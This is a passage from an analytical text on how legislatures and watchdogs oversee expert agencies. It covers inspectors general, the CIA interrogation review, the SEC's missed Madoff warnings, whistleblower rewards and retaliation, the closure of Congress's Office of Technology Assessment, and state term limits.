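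The largest challenge came from a ten-month forecasting tournament, which Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

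These results are less contradictory than they look. The brewery students made one or two decisions, whereas the forecasters answered many questions and could learn from their mistakes. Unlike hospital managers, the forecasters also could not influence the events they were predicting or alter their scores. An overseer who knows less than the people they oversee will struggle to be the well-informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend for process accountability.

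Overseers who judge by results also tend to read too much into a single result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told students about a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision to operate more highly if they heard that the man had survived than if they heard that he had died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions. This outcome bias leads people to criticize good decisions that turn out badly and excuse bad ones that turn out well. Gilad Feldman and colleagues found the effect again in a larger replication in 2023.

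The students had all the relevant facts about the decision, so the result should not have changed their rating. An overseer with less information than the surgeon, however, learns something from a death. Suppose that half of all decisions to operate are careless, and that 8% of patients die after a sensible decision and 16% after a careless one. After a death, the chance that the decision was careless rises from 50% to 67%. That would justify looking into the case, but a third of the deaths would still have followed sensible decisions.

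### When judging by outcomes is sound

Outcome-based oversight works best when results arrive soon and often. An emergency department sees many patients every day, so a few unlucky cases hardly affect its figures. Overseers of a central bank may need years of inflation data to tell whether an official performed badly or was unlucky.

Someone who is not being overseen and does not benefit from good figures should also measure the results. English ministers were independent of the hospitals but still wanted waits to fall. Patient surveys gave a useful second measurement. Bevan and Hood also recommend unpredictable checks, which they compare to speed cameras because drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

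It must also be hard for the overseen to improve the measured result by neglecting something else. Ensuring this takes some expertise, because an outsider might never think to ask about follow-up appointments at an eye clinic. Visits can help, since inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip from staff.

Even accurately measured outcomes are a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a nuclear plant is equally likely to be safe, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, or dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance. After 20 years without an accident, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 45%. The overseer may not get better evidence until a serious accident happens. For risks like this, the overseer has to examine the precautions, which takes much of the expertise that judging by outcomes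 was meant to make unnecessary.

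## Inspectors general and whistleblowers

A legislature that can't examine an agency's precautions itself can get help from people inside the agency. It can put an official there to investigate, or encourage employees to report what they see. In the US, these investigators are called inspectors general, and they report both to the head of their agency and to Congress. Inspectors general exposed the false waiting times in Phoenix and audited the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes.

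### Powers and protections

Congress created the modern system with the Inspector General Act of 1978, which initially covered twelve departments and agencies. The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest agencies with the Senate's approval, and must choose them for integrity and ability regardless of party. At many smaller agencies, including the SEC, the agency's own leaders appoint the inspector general.

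An inspector general can read the agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, but can only recommend changes. The head of the agency has general supervision over the inspector general but normally can't stop an investigation. The inspector general writes a report for Congress twice a year, such as the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026. The agency's head must pass the report on within 30 days, and may add comments but not change the text. The limit is seven days for a report of an especially serious problem.

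An inspector general's duties to report to the agency's head and to Congress can conflict. One who tells Congress a great deal may lose the cooperation of agency staff, while one who stays close to the agency's head may be of little use to Congress.

Congress passed a separate law for the CIA's inspector general in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The CIA's director can halt an investigation by the inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees.

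### What the CIA's inspector general saw

John Helgerson, then the CIA's inspector general, began reviewing the interrogation programme in January 2003, after the head of the agency's clandestine service told him that officers might have used unauthorised methods on al-Nashiri. Other employees had told Helgerson's office that they feared the CIA was violating human rights at a site abroad. People inside the agency were therefore able to raise an alarm when the detainees could not.

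A team of twelve conducted the CIA Inspector General's review, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004). According to the Inspector General, the team collected more than 38,000 pages of documents and carried out over 100 interviews, including one with the CIA's director.

Helgerson's staff also watched the interrogation tapes that the CIA later destroyed. A lawyer from the agency's general counsel's office had already watched them in late 2002 to check whether the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's opinion and whether their written reports were accurate. He reported no deviation from the opinion or the reports.

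When Helgerson's staff watched the tapes in May 2003, they found that the waterboarding differed from the technique in the Justice Department's opinion, which described a small, controlled amount of water on a damp cloth. The interrogators had continuously poured large volumes over a cloth covering the detainee's mouth and nose. One of them explained that the CIA's technique was different because it was "for real". The staff counted 83 applications of water and heard somebody threaten to cut the throat of Abu Zubaydah's mother. Eleven of the 92 tapes were blank, and the recordings did not cover a 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions.

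The lawyer had been able to compare the same tapes with the same opinion, but unlike Helgerson's staff, he worked for the office that advised the programme. This may explain why they reached different conclusions, although a single pair of reviews can't prove it. Once the tapes were gone, the inspector general's description became the main independent record of them.

The review was weaker on whether the interrogations produced useful intelligence. The CIA Inspector General concluded that the effectiveness of particular techniques could not "be so easily measured", and the Senate study found that the review repeated some of the agency's inaccurate claims. To judge the value of a detainee's answer, investigators had to know what the CIA already knew about al-Qaeda, but the analysts who knew this best worked for the centre that ran the programme. Similarly, the agency's medical office had objected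 that the people who applied the techniques also helped the programme assess how well they worked.

### Who read the review, and what happened to its author

Helgerson finished the review on 7 May 2004. Ten days later he sent it to Brent Scowcroft, the chairman of the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president on whether intelligence activities are legal. Scowcroft had asked for it, according to the CIA Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004). Scowcroft later wanted the source documents as well. In *Letter re Report of Special Review*, Helgerson told him to ask the CIA's general counsel for those that its lawyers had written.

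The Justice Department and the leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees also received the inspector general's review in 2004. It contained much of what the Senate committee needed to know, but the other members of both committees could not read it until 2006. In June 2004 George Tenet, the CIA's director, suspended the techniques while the administration reconsidered the law and policy, but the agency was using them again by August.

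In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden had a senior aide examine the office of Helgerson, the agency's inspector general. Some officers had complained that Helgerson's investigators were slow and biased against people who worked on detention. Those complaints deserved a hearing, since an unfair investigation can ruin a career. But Hayden was responsible for a programme that Helgerson had criticised, and a government-wide council of inspectors general already handled complaints about its members.

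Early in 2008 Helgerson accepted several changes, including an ombudsman to hear employees' complaints and a reviewer to check the quality of his office's reports. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these changes softened later investigations, but his successors would have known that a critical report might lead the director to investigate them.

### Six warnings about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

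Harry Markopolos worked for a rival investment firm in Boston. His employers asked him to copy Madoff's results, and he quickly concluded that nobody could have produced them honestly. He sent the SEC versions of his analysis in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

Two of his arguments show how much the reader had to understand. One concerned how rarely Madoff's strategy appeared to lose money. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and to limit his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. A fund that invested with him had reported losses in only 7 of 174 months. If a strategy had a one-in-four chance of losing money each month, independent of other months, the chance of so few losses would be less than one in a trillion.

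In his other argument, Markopolos estimated that Madoff would have needed more options contracts than existed on the exchange. In 2005 one contract on the index that Madoff said he used covered roughly $55,000 of shares, so he would have needed about 545,000 contracts to protect $30 billion. Madoff could have bought contracts privately from large banks, but Markopolos thought they would have cost too much. The SEC could have asked the banks whether they had sold him any.

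### Why the SEC did not find the fraud

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the SEC's work, including a relationship between Madoff's niece and an SEC official who had worked on an examination of his firm. This counts against regulatory capture as an explanation. The report did find that the SEC had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints (quoted in beSpacific, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*). The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, presented his account to the Senate Banking Committee in September 2009 (Kotz (2009), *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

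Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff, carried out three examinations and opened two investigations. Kotz found that none of the examinations or investigations was thorough or competent. A young lawyer who had joined the SEC 19 months earlier did most of the work on the 2006 investigation, and her team had little or no experience of Ponzi schemes. Earlier examiners had concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders, because they knew about it.

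The staff repeatedly came close to an independent check on whether Madoff traded at all.

| Source outside Madoff's firm | What SEC staff did | What the source showed or could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The brokers' own regulatory body | Drafted a request for trading data but did not send it, because the data would take too long to review | Whether Madoff had made the trades he claimed |
| A financial institution that Madoff said handled his trades | Asked for records, but did not follow up the answer | No relevant trading in the account |
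| The central depository for American shares | Obtained Madoff's account number from him, but did not get the records | Less than $18 million of the relevant shares on a day when one client fund alone supposedly had $2.5 billion |

Madoff later told Kotz that after he gave the staff his account number in 2006, he expected them to catch him the following Monday.

Markopolos's analysis was difficult for somebody who didn't understand options, but the staff could have tested it with a phone call to the depository. They needed enough expertise to realise that his argument led to this simple test. Officials in New York discounted his complaint partly because he was neither an employee of Madoff's firm nor one of its investors, and they thought he might want to harm a competitor. An overseer who can't assess an argument may instead judge it by the motives of the person making it.

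The SEC did employ people who understood Markopolos. Ed Manion, an examiner in Boston with experience in the investment business, took him seriously for years and helped him send his complaints. But the New York office was responsible for Madoff's firm. Fire-alarm oversight fails if the person who receives the complaint can't understand it or won't check it.

Kotz investigated after Madoff had confessed. His investigation explained very well why the examiners had failed, but an inspector general who waits for a scandal can only help prevent later ones.

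### Who exposes corporate fraud

Single cases can't show how often insiders matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and traced who first exposed each fraud.

Of the frauds that the companies' own management did not reveal, employees exposed 17%. Industry regulators and other government bodies outside the financial markets exposed 13%, the media another 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%. Employees lack auditors' formal powers, but they come across evidence while doing their jobs.

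These shares cover only detected frauds. In a later study, the same researchers estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. They based the estimate on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors and brought them unusually close scrutiny. The people who expose the frauds that are easiest to find may not be the best placed to find the rest.

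The 2010 study also found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care may differ in other ways. For instance, doctors and nurses may feel a stronger duty to patients.

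### Rewards, retaliation and false alarms

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether whistleblower rewards prevent fraud by studying the SEC's award programme, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created. Some companies already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the new programme changed less for them. Berger and Lee found that, compared with these companies, the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to such rewards. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

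Whistleblowers have good reason to be afraid. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and his colleagues could name the employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important responsibilities. Government employees report less retaliation. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment appeals, surveyed about 42,000 federal workers in 2010. Roughly a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them said they had experienced threats or reprisals. Both figures rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and they are hard to compare because people who exposed a major corporate fraud are an extreme group.

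Protecting whistleblowers can encourage false reports. In a laboratory experiment by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, employees could report a misbehaving employer, or falsely accuse an honest one to avoid being fired. Protecting anyone who claimed to believe their accusation increased both true and false reports. Participants playing prosecutors then became less willing to investigate, which could cancel the deterrent effect on employers. Stricter conditions for protection reduced the problem.

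### Sorting 27,000 tips

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the information must come from the whistleblower's "independent knowledge or independent analysis", so an outside analyst such as Markopolos can now qualify.

The table combines the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and its report for 2025 with Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

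| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | People who received one | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | Over $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | Over $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Awards vary widely because a few are very large, such as the roughly $98 million that two people shared in 2024. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, considers the SEC stingier than it used to be but still strongly committed to the programme. Future awards may shrink because they are a share of the money collected, and the SEC's enforcement actions produced orders for about $1.1 billion in 2026, down from $17.9 billion the year before.

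The number of tips the SEC receives is a poor measure of how much it learns. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in 2025, and the SEC had to decide which of the rest deserved an investigation.

Suppose that 2% of those 15,000 tips, or 300, describe a real fraud, and that skilled staff recognise 80% of these and wrongly select 5% of the rest. They would pick out 240 real frauds and 735 false alarms, so about one selected tip in four would be real. Less skilled staff who recognised 60% of the real ones and wrongly selected 15% of the rest would pick out 180 real frauds among 2,385 tips, or about one in thirteen. They would have more than twice as many cases to investigate and would find fewer frauds. Offering larger rewards might bring in more real tips, but it would also make this sorting harder.

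To discourage frivolous claims for whistleblower awards, the SEC permanently barred five people in 2025 who had filed them repeatedly. It also reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited too long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

### Reporting secrets to Congress

An SEC whistleblower can also talk to a newspaper, but an intelligence employee who gives one classified information may go to prison. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 instead gives intelligence employees a route to the congressional intelligence committees for reporting an "urgent concern". Urgent concerns include a serious abuse or violation of the law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or retaliation for reporting such a problem, but not disagreements about policy.

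The employee first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general passes it to the agency head, who has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

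Despite its name, the 1998 law did not prohibit retaliation. A directive from President Obama in 2012 and a law in 2014 did. Both barred agencies from retaliating by revoking a security clearance, which intelligence officers need to work. But employees generally have to rely on inspectors general and internal panels to enforce these rules.

In 2002, technical staff at the NSA complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive programme for analysing communications. They said the agency had rejected a cheaper and better system built by its own employees. The inspector general's auditors largely agreed. In 2007, however, FBI agents searched the complainants' homes while looking for the source of newspaper stories about NSA surveillance. The government later charged Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped the auditors, with ten felonies. The case collapsed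 in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The investigators said they were pursuing leaks, but employees who watched the case might reasonably have concluded that even complaining through the official channel was dangerous.

The head of an agency can also delay a complaint. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, did not send it to the congressional intelligence committees within the required seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that the law did not cover it because it concerned the president's diplomacy and not an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without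 revealing its contents, and the administration released it in September under public pressure. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

In a more recent dispute, an employee complained in May 2025 that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had restricted access to an intelligence report for political reasons, which she denied. The complaint did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026, and the employee's lawyer accused Gabbard of blocking it. The inspector general's office had not found the allegation against her credible, and Gabbard said that the law therefore set no deadline for her to provide instructions on sending the complaint securely. She also said she had learned only in December that she needed to provide them.

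If that reading is right, the route that should protect an employee from an inspector general's mistake has no time limit, and the person the employee accuses may control it. Giving the agency a role makes sense because a careless complaint could expose an intelligence source or method. A deadline for the agency's instructions would address that risk without letting the agency delay indefinitely.

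An employee with a classified complaint also needs a lawyer with a security clearance. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had represented the 2019 complainant. Zaid sued and won a court order, and the government appealed. The appeals court scheduled arguments for May 2026, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supported Zaid.

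### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) puts the number at 17. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". They then lost access to their buildings and computers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

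The law did not limit the president's reasons for dismissing an inspector general, but since 2008 it had required him to tell Congress 30 days in advance. Trump dismissed several in his first term and gave little explanation beyond a loss of confidence, so in 2022 Congress also required "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reports. When he dismissed more inspectors general in January 2025, he gave neither the notice nor the reasons.

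Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including Michael Missal, who led the office that had exposed the waiting times in Phoenix. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the Inspector General Act, but refused to reinstate them. The president could give notice and dismiss them again after 30 days, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she did not consider the loss of those 30 days irreparable harm. She left open whether the notice requirement was constitutional.

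Reyes then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The June 2026 decision let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, striking down a limit on the reasons for dismissal. The Inspector General Act contains no such limit, so the decision did not directly settle whether Congress can require notice and an explanation. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the remaining claims without a trial. The plaintiffs had not regained their posts.

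Inspectors general also rely on investigators and employees whom civil service law protects. Trump's administration has argued that the president's constitutional powers override that law too. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge* that federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument in October 2026. PJ Media's *Federal Court Defies Supreme Court, Rules Trump Can't Fire DEI Officers* (2026) reports that, days after *Slaughter*, an appeals court had also ruled for 19 intelligence officers whom the government had fired over their work on diversity programmes. The court held that the officers should have had a chance to appeal or seek reassignment.

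### Should the president be able to dismiss them?

The constitutional argument for dismissal is that voters elect the president to run the executive branch, which includes inspectors general. These unelected officials can demand documents and start investigations that damage careers. In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, and "then, and only then, can they remain accountable to the President". According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, Justice Department lawyers also argued that the Inspector General Act permits removal "at any time and with no preconditions" because the notice requirement is in a separate sentence.

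There is also a practical case for allowing removal, because an inspector general may be incompetent or abuse the office. In October 2024 a committee of inspectors general found that Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, had abused his authority, and it suggested action up to and including removal. Only the president could remove him. Trump kept him when he dismissed other inspectors general three months later.

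An inspector general who can be fired overnight has a reason to avoid embarrassing the president. Congress also loses information, because it depends on inspectors general to examine records it can't see or wouldn't understand. After firing one, the president can choose a more sympathetic replacement. Trump's nominee for the Labor Department was Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. A political background makes a favourable report harder for the president's opponents to trust, even though it doesn't prove bias.

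Requiring notice and reasons is a modest compromise. The president can still remove any inspector general, but Congress has a month to ask what the inspector general was investigating and judge whether the explanation is plausible. Legislators don't need to understand an agency's work to do this. The requirement achieves little when a president ignores it, as when Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful but left the inspectors general out of their jobs. Congress could strengthen the notice period by keeping dismissed inspectors general at work until the 30 days have passed, though the Supreme Court might not allow it.

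## How legislatures gain and lose their own experts

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, and a president can dismiss them. A legislature can also employ its own experts, or let its members serve long enough to become experts. Both sources of expertise have shrunk abruptly in the United States. Congress closed its science advice office in 1995, and 21 states adopted term limits for legislators between 1990 and 2000. Researchers can treat these changes somewhat like experiments and study what happened to oversight after legislatures lost expertise, but other things usually changed at the same time.

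### A science office for Congress

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that the scientists who advised them on large technical programmes were often the people who had proposed them and would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Congressman Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies" (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). Kunkle (1995) argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that Congress created OTA more to get independent advice than out of concern about technology's effects on the environment.

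Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on OTA's board, which appointed the director. Committee chairs could request studies, and the law required executive agencies to give OTA information when it asked. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by a Republican congressman who had supported OTA, reports that it also consulted as many as 1,500 outsiders in some years. OTA's reports set out the options without recommending one. It published about 750 reports and papers, and by 1995 it employed about 200 people and cost $22 million a year.

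One of its studies concerned lie detectors. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan authorized agencies to require employees to take polygraph tests during leak investigations, and the Defense Department wanted to test more of its staff routinely. A House committee asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA found some evidence for using them to investigate specific incidents, but very little for using them to screen large numbers of people.

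An example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time. If investigators test ten suspects, one of whom is guilty, about half of those who fail will be guilty. If an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom have leaked secrets, nine of the leakers will fail, and so will 999 innocent employees. A legislator needs no training in psychology to follow this or to ask an agency how it would deal with the 999.

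Congress temporarily blocked the Defense Department's expansion of polygraph testing, and in 1984 the White House suspended the polygraph part of Reagan's order. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using the tests to screen workers. OTA's report gave opponents a strong argument, but many members also objected on civil liberties grounds and might have voted the same way without the report.

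It is hard to know how often OTA made a difference. The Scientist wrote in 1995 that its reports "occasionally" had a clear effect on Congress. Houghton credited OTA's work on computers in schools with eventually persuading policymakers to invest in teachers as well as machines. But a committee that requests a study is already interested in the subject, so nobody can say what it would have done without the study.

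### Why Congress closed it

OTA's most frequent critics said it was too slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes made its decision by then.

Others accused OTA of bias. In 1984 it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter that cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that some OTA staff had put discrediting the plan before balanced analysis. It also said that experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos laboratory disputed the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they praised it, but Heritage said they were unsympathetic to missile defence too. Members who couldn't follow the physics still had to choose which experts to trust, even though Congress had created OTA to solve that problem.

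Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in January 1995 after promising to cut its staff. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, admitted that OTA had done good work but argued that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, could do the same job. The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service. Senators objected that the two organisations worked too differently, and the final law closed OTA instead.

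Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but soon went back to requesting about as many as before. GAO began to assess technology in 2002 with a study of biometric checks at the border, for which it consulted 35 outside experts. By April 2020 it had published 16 such assessments, fewer than one a year, while OTA at its busiest had published up to 55 reports a year. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team also audits federal science programmes and publishes two-page briefings, which partly answers the complaint that OTA was slow. *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget*, a MeriTalk article, lists emerging science and technology among GAO's five priorities for 2027.

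### Term limits in the states

Voters approved most of the state term limits, often against legislators' wishes. Courts or legislatures later removed them in six of the 21 states that had adopted them. The strictest limits left little time to learn. Michigan's original rule limited members of its lower house to six years. If every member had served all six, about a third would have been new after each election, and nobody, including the Speaker, would have begun a term with more than four years' experience there. In California, Willie Brown was Speaker of the Assembly from 1980 to 1995, but six people held the post between the end of 1996 and early 2010.

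John Carey and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 legislators across all 50 states in 2002. Those in states with term limits reported that governors and state agencies had more influence, and that party leaders and committee chairs had less. The limits hardly changed what kind of people won election, so new members did not bring other expertise to replace what the legislature had lost. But members with term limits paid less attention to their districts and more to other concerns, which supporters of the limits might welcome.

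Surveys measure only what legislators believe, but Thad Kousser's 2005 book on term limits also examined what legislatures did. He found that legislatures with term limits changed less of the governor's proposed budget and adopted fewer innovative policies. In a study of California, Kousser and Bruce Cain found that committees screened out fewer weak bills and that oversight of the executive declined significantly. Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues interviewed Michigan legislators before and after term limits took effect and found that legislators gave lower priority to monitoring state agencies afterwards.

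These results do not isolate the effect of expertise. The measure that introduced California's term limits also cut the legislature's spending by 38%, so the state lost experienced staff as well as experienced members. Term limits also weaken legislators' incentive to work. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall found in 2022 that state legislators who could not run again sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes. A legislator in their last term may therefore do less oversight than a newcomer despite knowing more.

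Opponents of term limits had also predicted that power would move to staff and lobbyists, but the evidence for this is weaker. A 2007 study by Karl Kurtz, Cain and Richard Niemi compared states with and without limits and found mixed effects. Lobbyists lost friendships with senior members and constantly had to introduce themselves to new ones, but new members needed more help. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in a 2014 study that legislatures with fewer resources were more likely to use bills that a business-backed group had drafted for state legislators to copy.

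California voters relaxed their state's term limits in 2012, and Michigan voters did the same in 2022. Both states now allow legislators 12 years in total, which they can spend in one chamber. This should let them learn more about the agencies they oversee.

### Staff numbers and presidential power

Members of Congress have no such limits, apart from rules on some committees and leadership posts, but they have fewer committee staff than they used to. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, found that committee staff numbers fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Staff in members' own offices spend more time answering constituents, which leaves less for policy.

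Low pay makes it hard to keep good staff. Issue One, a political reform group, estimated that in 2020 about one in eight congressional staff in Washington earned less than a living wage, which it put at $42,610. House leaders introduced a minimum salary of $45,000 in 2022. The lowest-paid staff mostly answer phones and letters, but some would become policy experts if they could afford to stay.

Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower tested whether a legislature's resources affect how far a president acts alone. They studied executive orders from 1905 to 2013, which presidents could issue without a vote in Congress. Congress had little capacity to check the president before the mid-1940s, and much more once it gave its committees permanent professional staff in 1946. When their opponents controlled Congress, presidents in the earlier period issued more orders, which suggests that they were going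 around it, while those in the later period issued fewer.

Much else changed in the 1940s, including the size of the federal government and the law on how agencies make rules. These changes would explain the result only if they affected presidents differently depending on who controlled Congress, so Bolton and Thrower's evidence is better than a simple comparison of the two periods. Counting executive orders may still miss directives that presidents issued as memoranda or informal instructions instead. The study also measures Congress's capacity as a whole, so it can't show how much of the effect came from expert staff.

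The budgets of the agencies that support Congress show how a legislature can threaten its own supply of expertise. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

| Agency | 2025 budget | House committee's proposal for 2026 | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 811.9 | 415.4 | 811.9 |
| Congressional Research Service | 136.1 | 141.1 | 136.1 |
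| Congressional Budget Office | 70.0 | 72.0 | 74.8 |

The House committee wanted to halve GAO's budget while increasing the other two. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reports that Democrats called the cut retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld money Congress had approved. A general wish to save money would not explain why the committee singled out GAO. The bill would also have stopped GAO from suing over withheld money without Congress's permission, which supports the Democrats' interpretation.

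In May 2026 the House committee proposed $611.9 million for GAO in 2027, a cut of 25%, and again tried to restrict its lawsuits. In November Senate Republicans proposed $860 million and no restriction (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December.

Even the threat of a cut may have led staff to leave GAO. Almost 200 people left after the 2025 dispute, many through early retirement or buyouts, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. The $860 million GAO requested would pay for about 10% fewer posts than the agency had in late 2024. Its acting head told the House that some investigations might start later as a result.

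### Staff who used to work for the agency

A legislature that can't train its own experts can hire them from the agencies it oversees. This is tempting for the congressional intelligence committees because, as Zegart found, hardly any of their members have worked in intelligence. *Spooks on the Hill* (Johnson and Wieder 2017) traced the careers of people who had worked on the two committees' professional staffs since 2001. More than a third had come from the intelligence agencies, including over 40 from the CIA. The true share is probably higher, because many careers left no public record. Former staff's guesses ranged from half to nearly all.

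Critics fear that committee staff who came from the agencies will protect their old colleagues or favourite programmes. Mieke Eoyang, who worked for the House committee from 2007 to 2010 and had no intelligence background, worried about staff "going native", particularly when an agency later rehired them. Agencies also put pressure on former employees. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst who had by then worked for the House committee for several years, said a CIA official tried in 2009 to make him support the agency's view of Iran's nuclear programme.

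But former insiders may ask better questions. Eoyang compared hearings to a game of 20 questions in which officials answered only if a member had phrased the question exactly right. An official might say the agency did not do something "under that authority", and a former employee would know to ask about the other authorities. Former insiders also have security clearances and friends who can tell them what to look for.

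Suppose a former insider would notice 60% of the problems in a secret programme and an outsider would notice 20%. The insider would have to keep quiet about more than two-thirds of what they noticed before the outsider became more useful. But the insider might keep quiet about the most serious problems, because reporting those would do the most damage to people they knew.

Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Johnson and Wieder used career histories and interviews but did not compare the work of former insiders with that of other staff. Studies of regulators who move to and from industry have found both leniency and toughness. In at least one case, the Senate's study of CIA interrogations, a background in the agencies did not prevent severe criticism. Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, led the study, and Alissa Starzak, a former CIA lawyer, was another of the main investigators.

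A committee can reduce the risk by pairing former insiders with people from elsewhere and limiting how soon the insiders can return to the agency. The CIA says it does not let current employees serve on the committees' staffs.

### Lobbyists who write the questions

On subjects other than intelligence, legislators can borrow expertise from lobbyists. Hall and Miler's *What Happens After the Alarm?* studies a 1997 dispute over an EPA proposal for stricter limits on smog and soot. Manufacturers said the rule would cost jobs and questioned the evidence that fine soot particles harmed people. Health and environmental groups supported the rule.

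The researchers interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists and asked how often each had contacted the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee or their staff. They then counted the substantive points each member made for or against the rule in five hearings and in letters to the EPA.

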